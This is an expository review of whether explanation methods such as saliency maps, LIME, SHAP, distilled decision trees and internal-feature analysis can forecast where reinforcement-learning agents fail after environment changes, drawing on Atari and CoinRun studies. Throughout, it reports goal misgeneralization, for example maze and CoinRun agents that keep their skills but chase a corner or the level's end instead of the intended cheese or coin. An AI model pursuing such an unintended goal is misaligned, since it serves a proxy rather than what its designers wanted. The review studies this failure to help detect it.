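# Can explanation methods predict in advance where an AI agent will fail when its environment changes?

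## What it means for an explanation to predict a failure

An explanation method is any procedure that shows what a trained AI system's outputs depend on. It may produce a heatmap over an image, a list of readable rules, or an analysis of activity inside a neural network. Developers mostly use these methods to debug systems and to help users decide when to trust an output. Using them to predict a failure is more demanding. Someone must study an explanation of an AI agent and identify a change in the agent's environment that will make it fail, before anyone has tested that change.

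### How an agent comes to follow the wrong rule

An agent is a system that acts in an environment, such as a video game or a warehouse. Agents are often trained with reinforcement learning, in which the agent repeatedly observes the current state of the environment, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates the total reward to expect from a given state if the agent follows its policy (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*).

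Training adjusts the policy to increase total reward in the training environment. The designer's intention affects training only through the reward, which leaves room for mistakes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in computer-generated mazes. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, so going to the cheese and going to that corner earned the same reward. When the experimenters moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

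The general condition behind this is underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) compare it to a set of equations with too many unknowns, such as x + y = 10, which has endless solutions and no basis for choosing among them. In machine learning, many possible models can score equally well on held-out data, which are examples from the training source that developers set aside for testing. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines settings such as the network's starting weights. In applications from medical imaging to language, the models matched on held-out data but diverged when tested in other ways.

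Held-out data of this sort is in-distribution, meaning it comes from the same source as the training data. Data from a different source is out-of-distribution. Distribution shift is the general situation in which the inputs a system receives in use differ statistically from those it received in training. An environment change is a specific alteration that a person could write down and try, such as moving the cheese.

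In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, a toy task small enough that we can list the competing rules. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, appeared in the other two corners. A network could therefore succeed by recognizing shape, counting white pixels or checking location. This network learned location, and its performance fell to random guessing when position no longer matched category. Location was a shortcut, meaning a cue that the system has come to rely on and that goes with the right answer in training but not in general.

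The environment changes that make a network fail depend on the rule it learned. Changing the size of the figures would have broken a network that counted white pixels but not one that checked location, and moving the figures would have broken only the second. A forecaster has to find out which rule this network follows and cannot tell from the training pictures.

Sometimes the training data suggests where a system will fail. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they already suspect. Anyone who looked through the photographs could have foreseen trouble with unmarked skin. But they also report that two models trained identically except for the random seed can learn different shortcuts. Inspecting the data can't tell those models apart, so we would have to either test them in the changed environment or examine the trained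 models themselves. This is the best reason to hope that explanation methods might predict failures.

Ordinary testing will not predict this kind of failure, because relying on a shortcut can raise a model's score. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, planted artificial cues in images and varied how often each cue agreed with the correct label. The more often they agreed, the better their standard classifier scored on in-distribution tests, and the worse it scored when they assigned the cues at random.

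When its environment changes, an agent can keep its skills but pursue a different goal from the one intended, a failure that a classifier shows less clearly. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, and found it in the maze agent and in another agent that played the platform game CoinRun. In a variant of the maze, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward didn't favour colour over shape, so a person who knew only the task would have had to guess which object the agent would choose.

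### The main families of explanation

Saliency maps are heatmaps over an input that show which parts most affect the output, according to some method. The oldest method in common use relies on gradients. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel and plotted its size, so a pixel looks bright if a tiny change to it would move the score a lot. These maps tend to be noisy. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) instead uses a late layer of the network, where each channel responds to some larger visual pattern. It weights each channel by its average gradient, adds up the weighted channels, and keeps only the positive values. The map is as coarse as the layer it comes from, which is 14 by 14 cells in some standard networks. It can show that the cat in an image matters to the label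 "tiger cat" without showing which features of the cat matter.

A cruder approach is to alter the input and measure how the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square across an image while monitoring the classifier's output; where the output drops, the hidden region mattered. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) applies a similar idea to game-playing agents, using a local blur instead of a square, and draws separate maps for the policy and the value estimate. Masking has a weakness that Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) describe in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. If a language model is trained to judge the sentiment of single words, and the word is replaced with a blank token that never occurred in training, the model has learned nothing about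 the blank. Its output there comes largely from its starting weights and other accidents of training, which therefore affect the importance score. Hase and colleagues address this by including masked inputs in training, which lowered their models' accuracy by 0.7 points on average.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), hides many random combinations of words or image patches, records the model's outputs, and fits a weighted sum that approximates the model near one input. In the paper's best-known example, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appears in the message header. That word occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". A reader of this explanation can predict that removing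 the headers would harm the classifier's accuracy. The approximation holds only near one input, though, and Ribeiro and colleagues caution that features important there may not matter to the model overall.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which also gives each feature an attribution, a share of the output. SHAP starts from the average output, reveals the features one at a time, records how far each one moves the output, and averages these changes over every possible order. The shares add up exactly to the difference between the average and the actual output, but they do not always show what would happen if a feature were removed. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two cues is present and 0 if neither is. If both cues are present and the starting point is "neither", the first cue revealed gets the full credit of 1 and the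 second gets 0, so each averages one half. Removing only one cue would leave the output at 1, so an analyst who took "one half" to mean "removing this will hurt" would wrongly forecast a failure.

With readable policies, the explanation is itself a policy, written as rules or as a decision tree. In a tree, as *MAVIPER* (2022) describes, each inner node compares one feature of the state with a cutoff ("is the ball above the paddle?") and each leaf is an action. Some researchers train such a policy directly. Others distil it from a neural network, as in VIPER, the algorithm of *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). VIPER collects states, labels them with the actions the network would take, gives extra weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm, and fits a tree. It repeats this on a growing dataset and keeps the best tree. Because a distilled tree only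 imitates the network, a forecast from the tree applies to the network only where the two agree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a person can trace the path through a deep tree after the fact but cannot work out its decisions unaided.

The remaining family of methods looks inside the network. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites the first network's internal activity as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any given input. Researchers then try to match each entry, or feature, to a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes features, which describe what a model represents at a given point, from circuits, which are groups of components that work together across layers and explain how the model turns those representations into behaviour. According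 to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the strongest results so far concern narrow, well-defined behaviours, such as continuing a repeated pattern of text. Features also do not always carry over to new kinds of text. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a feature for refusing requests that researchers had identified from chat conversations but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still lists predicting behaviour in novel situations among the field's unsolved applications.

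### Plausible, faithful, predictive

People praise explanations for at least three properties, and an explanation can have one without the others. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what a person would expect or accept. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what actually causes the system's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflate these two. They add that human judges cannot measure faithfulness, because a judge would need to know how the model works, and someone who knew that would not need the explanation. Predictive power is how much an explanation improves forecasts of the system's behaviour under untested environment changes.

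The cheese maze shows that an explanation can be plausible and faithful without predicting a failure. Suppose a heatmap made during training shows a bright patch over the upper right corner, where the cheese sits. The map is plausible, since people expect a cheese-seeking agent to respond to cheese. It may well be faithful too, if altering those pixels changes which direction the agent chooses. But it can't predict what happens when the cheese moves, because the bright patch covers both the cheese and the corner.

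Faithfulness on familiar data also doesn't guarantee faithfulness on unfamiliar data. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes an experiment with data on Californian homes. A neural network learned from the middle 80% of the income range, and a simple linear model learned to imitate the network. The network was more accurate than the linear model within that range. On the highest tenth of incomes, the network's typical error rose from 0.519 to 0.927, and the linear model was more accurate. Someone who had studied only the linear model would have underestimated the network's error on those incomes.

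An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine heatmaps that highlight random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model's answer when punctuation was highlighted and would make better decisions, although none of the maps reflected the model's reasoning.

### Before the change, after it, and after the failure

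That imaginary heatmap catches individual errors, but it would not help anyone foresee that, say, a switch from news articles to text messages will ruin the model. A warehouse robot that carries boxes to a loading dock can illustrate the difference. On Monday, an engineer studies an explanation of the robot's policy and writes down that it will fail if anyone removes the yellow tape on the floor. This is a forecast about an environment change. On Tuesday, the tape is gone, and a monitor flags single errors, raising an alarm during some deliveries but not others. On Wednesday, someone examines a crashed delivery and concludes that the robot had been following the tape, which explains a failure that has already happened.

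Explaining an agent's failure after it happens is much easier than predicting it. The investigator already knows that the agent failed and what had changed in its environment, and can look for a heatmap or an internal feature that fits the story. An engineer trying to predict failures in advance has to consider every possible change. A method that explains past failures well may therefore be useless for prediction, and published examples of "explanations that reveal failures" often come from investigations done after the failure.

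Lee and colleagues draw a related distinction between repairing known failures, detecting faulty mechanisms behind outputs that look correct, and predicting failures before they appear. They also warn that the word "prediction" can mislead, because in machine learning it usually means a model's output, such as a label for an image. For the Monday task, the relevant meaning is the scientific one, a falsifiable claim about what will happen under stated conditions. Lee and colleagues want explanations to meet that standard.

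### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the engineer lists six possible changes to the warehouse and defines harm in advance, for instance as a fall of 20 percentage points in the share of deliveries that succeed. The engineer uses the explanation to predict that three of the changes will cause harm. Then the team tests all six.

| Change | Named as harmful | Turned out harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the floor tape | yes | yes |
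| Move the loading dock | yes | yes |
| Dim the lights | yes | no |
| Add a second robot | no | yes |
| Repaint the shelves | no | no |
| Use larger boxes | no | no |

Precision is the share of the named changes that did harm, here two out of three. Recall is the share of the harmful changes that the engineer named, also two out of three. Judging a forecast takes both numbers, because an engineer who named all six changes would have a recall of 1 but a precision of only 1/2, and the team would have learned nothing about where to look.

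Scores of two thirds on each measure mean little without a comparison to a baseline forecaster, which is a way of predicting failure that uses no explanation. The baseline might be the robot's own confidence, or a colleague who knows warehouses and has never seen the heatmap. If the colleague also gets 2/3 on both measures, the explanation has not been shown to add anything, even if it looked sensible. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses this comparison to test the explanations that language models give of their own answers. It scores them by how much better an observer predicts with the explanation than without it.

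Random guessing is another baseline. There are 20 ways to pick three changes out of six, and 10 of them include at least two of the harmful ones, so guessing would match the engineer half the time. It would produce a perfect pick once in 20 tries. An experiment with only a handful of environment changes can therefore show that an explanation method is bad more easily than it can show that one is good.

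Methods often give a ranking or a score instead of a yes or no. The usual measure is then AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose the engineer ranks the six changes from most to least worrying in the order of the table. Pairing each of the three harmful changes with each of the three harmless ones gives nine pairs. The ranking puts the harmful change higher in every pair except one, where it places the harmless dimmed lights above the harmful second robot, so its AUROC is 8/9, about 0.89.

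AUROC also applies to Tuesday's monitor, with deliveries in place of changes. It is then the chance that a failed delivery got a higher alarm score than a successful one. An AUROC of 0.9 would make the monitor valuable to the people running the warehouse, provided the robot's own confidence did not do as well. But it would not be evidence that anyone could have predicted on Monday that the floor tape would cause failures.

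## Atari agents: testing heatmaps by changing the game

According to Saulières, most experiments with saliency maps for reinforcement learning agents use games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. These games are useful for studying failure because an experimenter can alter one element of a game and see how the agent's score changes. At first, researchers inferred an agent's strategy from the bright areas of a heatmap and rarely altered the game.

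### A planted cue

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues ran one experiment in which they knew the right answer beforehand. Their blur-based heatmaps score each patch of a frame by how much blurring it changes the network's output. For every possible action the network computes a number, called a logit, before it turns these numbers into probabilities. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the logits for the original frame, and u₁′, u₂′ and so on are the logits for the blurred one, the saliency of the patch is

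S = ½ [(u₁ − u₁′)² + (u₂ − u₂′)² + …].

Suppose a game has three actions with logits 2, 1 and 0, and blurring the ball changes them to 1, 2 and 0. The saliency of the ball is then ½(1 + 1 + 0) = 1. Repeating this for a patch every five pixels gives the whole map.

Squaring the changes hides whether each logit rose or fell. If blurring the ball had moved the logits to 3, 0 and 0, its saliency would also have been 1, although the agent would favour its original action even more strongly. A bright patch therefore doesn't show that losing the information in it would change the agent's action. A dark patch can also mislead, because the blur affects only the current frame and these agents have a memory of earlier frames. As the ball approached the Pong agent's paddle, it was dark on the map. Greydanus and colleagues attributed this to the ball's predictable path, which meant the agent needed little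 information from any single frame.

The experimenters planted a cue by adding "hint pixels" to the top of the screen. The brightness of these pixels encoded the move that a strong expert agent chose for each frame. They trained new agents to predict the expert's moves. The "overfit" agents received true hints, while the control agents received random values in the same place and so had to use the ball, the paddle and other parts of the game. Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human baselines. The experimenters could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the heatmaps differed clearly in all three games, with the overfit agents' maps bright over the hints.

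They also showed 31 students videos of one overfit and one control agent playing Breakout, first without heatmaps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy. The number choosing the control agent rose from 11 to 18, the number choosing the overfit agent fell from 15 to 8, and the number who couldn't tell stayed at five. With the heatmaps, 21 students correctly named the hint pixels as the overfit agent's main source of information. Because everyone saw the plain videos first, some of the improvement may have come from seeing the agents a second time. With the heatmaps, 13 of the 31 students did not pick the control agent, even though the overfit agent's heatmap was bright over the hints.

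This was an easy test for a heatmap because the experimenters had planted the cue and knew where to look. The cue also sat in its own strip, which played no part in the game, so a bright patch there was unambiguous, unlike one in the cheese maze. Anyone who saw the strip light up could guess that scrambling it would ruin the agent's play, though Greydanus and colleagues don't report scrambling it. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that this is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified a heatmap. Elsewhere, Greydanus and colleagues inferred from the maps that their Pong agent had overfit to its particular opponent and was not robust. That is a forecast, but they didn't change the opponent to check it.

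Blurring can also reveal a cue that nobody planted. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) applied the same method to agents rewarded for moving right in the game Sonic the Hedgehog. The maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer, as well as background objects such as clouds, which scroll as the character advances. An agent shown only the scoreboard could still learn to reach the training target of 5,000 reward. When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard during training, average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The heatmaps revealed a real shortcut, but removing it raised reward by only about a tenth, so most of the poor performance on new levels must have had other causes.

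### From a bright patch to a testable claim

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers test their interpretations of these maps. Starting from 90 papers, they found 11 that made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. All 46 treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some seemed impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

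In two of the three tested claims, both from a 2019 paper by Annasamy and Sycara, the explanation came first, then the change, then the failure, which is the order that forecasting requires. Their visualizations suggested that a Ms. Pacman agent was memorizing positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside a path it had taken in training. The agent followed its old path and left the pellet uneaten. Their Space Invaders agent had a strong bias towards shooting from the left edge. When they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down, it kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. But these are two published successes. We don't know how many other changes would have done no harm, or whether someone who had only watched the agents play would have suggested the same changes.

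The remaining tested claim was about a Seaquest agent that seemed to ignore its oxygen gauge. Replays confirmed the claim by showing that the agent mostly died of suffocation, but this test did not change the game.

Atrey and colleagues propose a template to make such claims testable. Each claim states that certain concepts are salient, that this implies the agent has learned some representation, and that this representation results in some behaviour. Their main example is Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and heatmaps tend to light up around it. The corresponding claim is that the bricks are salient, which implies the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there.

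To fill in the template, the analyst must commit to a behaviour that someone else can look for. The template has no field for an environment change, so the analyst still has to think of one that would distinguish this explanation from competing ones.

The kind of change also matters. Blurring alters the picture but not the game, so it can produce a screen the game would never draw. As with the blank token in a language model, the network's reaction to such a screen may have little to do with how it behaves in play. Changing the game's state, such as the stored positions of the bricks, produces a screen that follows the game's own drawing rules, and play can continue from there. Ideally, the change preserves the concept being tested. For example, mirroring the wall moves the tunnel but keeps it intact. If a change alters several things at once, nobody can tell which of them the agent responded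 to.

Atari games have no easy built-in way to do this, so the experimenters used Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games that *ToyBox* (2018) introduced for testing agents. *Toybox* (2019) describes how a researcher can pause a game at any point, export and modify its state, then resume play.

### The tunnel, the score and the enemies

Atrey and colleagues trained agents on the games Breakout and Amidar with A2C, a standard algorithm that learns a policy and a value estimate together. They drew three kinds of heatmap for each case, using gradients, blurring, and object masking, which paints over a whole object in the background colour.

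The researchers reasoned that if the Breakout agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the bright patch on the heatmap should follow the tunnel wherever it goes. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the patch faded if the tunnel moved left and grew stronger if it moved right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, did not mirror the heatmap either. The brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was, so the heatmap had not shown a general skill of aiming at tunnels. They measured only the heatmap here, not the agent's score, so we don't know whether the agent would have played worse with a tunnel on the unfamiliar side.

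Only the Amidar score test measured performance. In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player has to cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright in the heatmap as the player's character, which is odd because the displayed score doesn't affect the enemies or the paths. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to track its position in a memorized route. The experimenters altered the displayed score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples.

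All four changes affected the agent's total reward, typically because it died early. Resetting or randomizing the number degraded play more than fixing it or making it count down. But the brightness over the score stayed close to its usual pattern under all four changes. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

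| Change to the displayed score | Object masking | Blurring | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Replaced by a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at one number | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Started at 3,000 and lowered at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The largest correlation for object masking, 0.274, means that brightness accounts for less than 8% of the variation in reward. The object-masking correlations are described in the paper's main text as statistically insignificant for all but one of the changes, but the appendix lists very small p-values for three of the four, so they are better described as weak than absent. Part of this weak relation may arise because, when an agent died early, the experimenters froze its reward and set its saliency to zero for the remaining steps, which lowered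 both.

These correlations use heatmap brightness measured while the altered game was running, so they bear on whether a heatmap could serve as an alarm during play. An analyst forecasting the damage beforehand would have had only the heatmap from the normal game, which was bright over the score. That brightness was good evidence that the agent depended on the score, and the analyst would have been right to predict that tampering with the score would hurt the agent. But the analyst would have had the same heatmap for all four changes and so couldn't have used it to rank them by harm. Predicting that a scrambled score does more harm than a frozen one requires knowing how the agent uses the score, which the heatmap doesn't show.

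The third case tested an impression that many viewers would share: enemies light up on the heatmap when they come close to the player, which suggests that the agent notices nearby threats and avoids them. Over 1,000 frames of Amidar, the object-masking maps showed no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its brightness. When the experimenters moved enemies nearer or farther away, the correlations stayed between −0.063 and 0.039. In the blurring maps, closer enemies tended to be slightly brighter during ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, but this tendency mostly disappeared when the experimenters set the distances. A developer who trusted the first impression would have taken a bright enemy as a sign that the agent had spotted a nearby danger. Again, the experimenters did not measure how well the agent dodged enemies.

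### Can two games support the conclusion?

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are exploratory rather than explanatory tools. A map can suggest a hypothesis about an agent, but an experiment is needed to support it.

Researchers had been inferring what an agent had learned directly from bright patches on a heatmap. A few clear counterexamples, even from a small study, are enough to show that this inference is unreliable, but not how often it fails. The experimenters picked behaviours that looked atypical, interesting or popular, in two games, with agents trained by a single algorithm, and they call their choice of model arbitrary. A random sample of claims might have held up better or worse.

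The more encouraging half of the conclusion, that heatmaps are good for exploration, has less support. If it is true, heatmaps should suggest better hypotheses than people would think of without them, but none of the three cases tests this. In the Amidar case, the heatmap drew attention to the score, which few people would have suspected, but the experimenters did not also alter something the heatmap left dark to see whether that would affect the agent's play.

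Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, came closer to such a comparison. They studied reward models, networks that learn to predict the reward and can then replace it when training an agent. In heatmaps made with the blurring method, the ball was brightest for their Breakout model and the score display was brightest for their Seaquest model. (Seaquest's display updates at the moment of the reward, so the model could predict the reward from a change in the display, but Breakout's updates one step too late.) When they removed the score display from both games, the Breakout model's output stayed the same and the Seaquest model's output became much noisier, as one would expect from the heatmaps.

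A disturbance in a model's output does not necessarily mean that an agent trained on it will fail. Michaud and colleagues trained agents on each model's output and compared them with agents trained on the true reward. In Seaquest, the agent trained on the model earned 41% as much as its counterpart when the score was on screen and 58% as much when it was removed. The method had correctly predicted a large disturbance in the model's output, but the agent did no worse relative to the one trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues call the method conservative because it flags major differences along with many that don't matter. When used for forecasting, it therefore produces false alarms, which lower its precision.

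### Newer tests with more games and algorithms

Newer work covers more games and agents, though it does not repeat the three case studies. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) alters the original games by overwriting the console's memory while a game runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, setting ten memory cells to zero turns every car black, which lowered the average score of agents trained with PPO, another common algorithm, from 31.4 to 24.6. In Kangaroo, when the enemies and falling coconuts were removed, human players' scores rose about fivefold, but the PPO agents' average score fell from 1,838 to 0.

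In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended this to 17 games and a range of algorithms. Every type of agent lost performance on average. They are also more critical of heatmaps, partly because Pong heatmaps had looked right for agents that relied on a shortcut. They believe only altering the environment can explicitly expose such reliance.

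Their results show that Atari agents are also fragile in games other than Amidar and when trained with algorithms other than A2C. They don't settle whether heatmaps help to forecast the failures, because nobody used heatmaps to rank the changes beforehand. For their comparison with human players, Blüml and colleagues also chose 15 changes under which most agents were already known to do worse. Predicting failure every time, without looking at a heatmap, would give excellent precision and perfect recall on that list. A fair test would also need many harmless changes.

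In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) included a harmless change to the game. Their result is the most favourable for heatmaps in this line of work. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms and added up the saliency on each object across many frames, instead of inspecting individual maps. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the saliency for agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, two closely related algorithms, and about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. QR-DQN agents scored about as well as A2C and PPO agents, so ordinary scores did not reveal this difference.

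Recolouring the bricks removed nearly all of the DQN and QR-DQN agents' reward at some points during training, but left the A2C and PPO agents' reward roughly unchanged. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Three other saliency methods also showed the concentration on bricks, which makes it less likely to be an artefact of one formula.

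That gives eight combinations of algorithm and change, of which two were harmful. An analyst who had predicted harm wherever the altered object held more than half the saliency would have been right about all eight. Someone picking two of the eight at random would find the harmful pair once in 28 tries, but that overstates the evidence, because DQN and QR-DQN are so similar that they hardly count as separate successes. An analyst using common sense might also have guessed that recolouring the bricks was riskier than recolouring the score display, but not which agents it would harm, so the heatmaps seem to have added some information.

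The rule about half the saliency is also easy to formulate after seeing the results. Beylier and colleagues did not report a prediction made in advance, and they mention predicting robustness as a possible future use of their method. They made only one kind of change to the bricks. If they had also moved or reshaped them, they might have had the same problem as in Amidar, where the heatmap showed which object mattered but not which change to it would harm the agent's performance.

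In all four games they examined, the distribution of saliency over objects differed systematically between algorithms, even among agents that played equally well. The earlier case studies used a single algorithm, so their findings may not apply to others. For example, conclusions about an A2C agent's heatmaps may not carry over to a DQN agent playing the same game.

Another response to the 2019 critique is to build a system whose workings are fully known, so that researchers can check explanations against the truth. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console in a form that gradient-based methods can analyse, and it reproduces the original's memory and screen exactly on 64 games. So far they have shown only that explaining this console is feasible. A method that passed such a test would have correctly explained how the console turns joystick movements into pixels. The test would not show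 whether the method can explain the agent, because the agent is still a trained network and nobody fully knows the rule it learned.

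## CoinRun: an agent that was explained first and failed later

In the Atari studies, researchers seldom recorded a forecast before altering the game. The platform game CoinRun offers something close to a natural experiment. In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues published a detailed explanation of an agent that played CoinRun. In 2021, another team moved one object in the game, and the same agent failed. Hilton and colleagues were not trying to forecast this failure, but we can ask whether a careful reader of their explanation would have predicted it.

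In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the right end, which is the only source of reward. A program generates each level at random, so the agent cannot succeed by memorizing a route. Hilton and colleagues trained their agent with PPO for about two billion time steps, after which it failed about one level in 200. The agent had no memory and chose each move from a single image of 64 by 64 pixels, so the game showed its velocity through the shades of two small squares in the top left corner.

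### From a hidden layer to a coin feature

The network output a policy and a value estimate. Only the coin earned a reward, so the value estimate amounted to the probability that the agent would complete the level, slightly discounted for the time it would take. Most of the published analysis concerned this estimate.

The first step was to divide the value estimate among the activations of a hidden layer, instead of among pixels. Hilton and colleagues chose the third of the network's five convolutional layers, because they had much more trouble finding interpretable features in the others. This layer holds 32 numbers, called channels, for each location in the image. Let A be the layer's activations and F the rest of the network, so that the value estimate is F(A). The method, integrated gradients, scales the activations up from zero to their actual size and averages the gradient along the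 way:

attribution = A × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα,

where the multiplication is entry by entry. The attributions add up to F(A) − F(0). Suppose F simply multiplies two activations, 2 and 3, to give 6. Multiplying each activation by its gradient at the end point would give each of them 6, for a total of 12. Integrated gradients gives each of them 3, and the total is correct.

That still leaves thousands of numbers per frame. Hilton and colleagues therefore sampled a few thousand frames and arranged the attributions in a large table, with a row for every location in every frame and a column for every channel. They then applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates such a table as the product of two much smaller ones with no negative entries. One of these lists a handful of patterns across the channels, and the other gives the strength of each pattern in each row. (Attributions can be negative,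 so they stored the positive and negative parts separately.)

The researchers named each pattern by looking at the image patches where it was strongest. One pattern corresponded to buzzsaws, another to enemies moving left, and another to coins. They gave each pattern its own colour so they could see which objects raised or lowered the value estimate during play. Coins usually raised it and enemies usually lowered it.

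### What the analysis predicted correctly

If the network uses the buzzsaw feature to detect buzzsaws, deleting it should make the agent run into them without affecting its other skills. Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights to remove this feature, and in a second version they removed the feature for left-moving enemies. They tested each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels failed, by cause.

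| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Buzzsaw failures rose more than thirtyfold, while the other kinds hardly changed. This result is much stronger evidence than a heatmap that looks right, because the explanation supported a specific claim that could have turned out false.

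The last row of the table shows that making the buzzsaws invisible raised buzzsaw failures by about 32 percentage points, while removing the feature raised them by about 12. The network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the explanation left out. Repeated editing made the agent about 50% blind to buzzsaws by this measure, and further editing damaged its other abilities.

The successful prediction was also about a change to the network, not the environment. The nearest environment change in the table is hiding the buzzsaws, and anyone who knew the rules of the game could have guessed that this would hurt the agent's performance. An estimate of the damage based on the feature edit would have been far too low.

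Hilton and colleagues also used their display to explain failures they had already seen. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which has no memory, drifted too far in mid-air and hit the buzzsaw. They describe these examples as cherry-picked. They also found momentary errors in the value estimate, which once jumped from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature.

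### Interpretable features and unseen levels

Interpretable features appeared only when the network was trained on many levels. To explain this, Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis that a network develops interpretable features if, and only if, its training varies enough at the corresponding level of abstraction. CoinRun changes the layout of objects from level to level, and the interpretable features corresponded to objects. But the game has only a few visual patterns, and the network's lower-level features seemed to be mostly memorized colour combinations.

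To test the idea, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two agents for each number. Two researchers separately judged how interpretable eight features of each agent were. The table shows averages over the two agents, and the interpretability figures are also averaged over the two researchers.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
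|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

The judgements were noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, because agents that memorize their levels produce smoother value estimates. They also stopped rating when they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues therefore call the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

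If the link holds, a developer who finds only muddled features in a network could predict that it will do badly on new levels, although running the agent on a few hundred new levels would give the same answer with less effort. But these unseen levels all came from the same generator as the training levels, and all had the coin at the right-hand end. The features are much less useful for predicting what the agent will do when the coin is somewhere else.

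### The coin moves

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an early version of their paper on goal misgeneralization, Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained their own agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, then tested them on new levels with the coin at random, accessible locations. The agents dodged obstacles as skilfully as before but generally ignored the coin. They sometimes ran into it by accident, and otherwise carried on to the end of the level. To check that this was not a quirk of their own training, the team also tested the network that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it behaved the same way.

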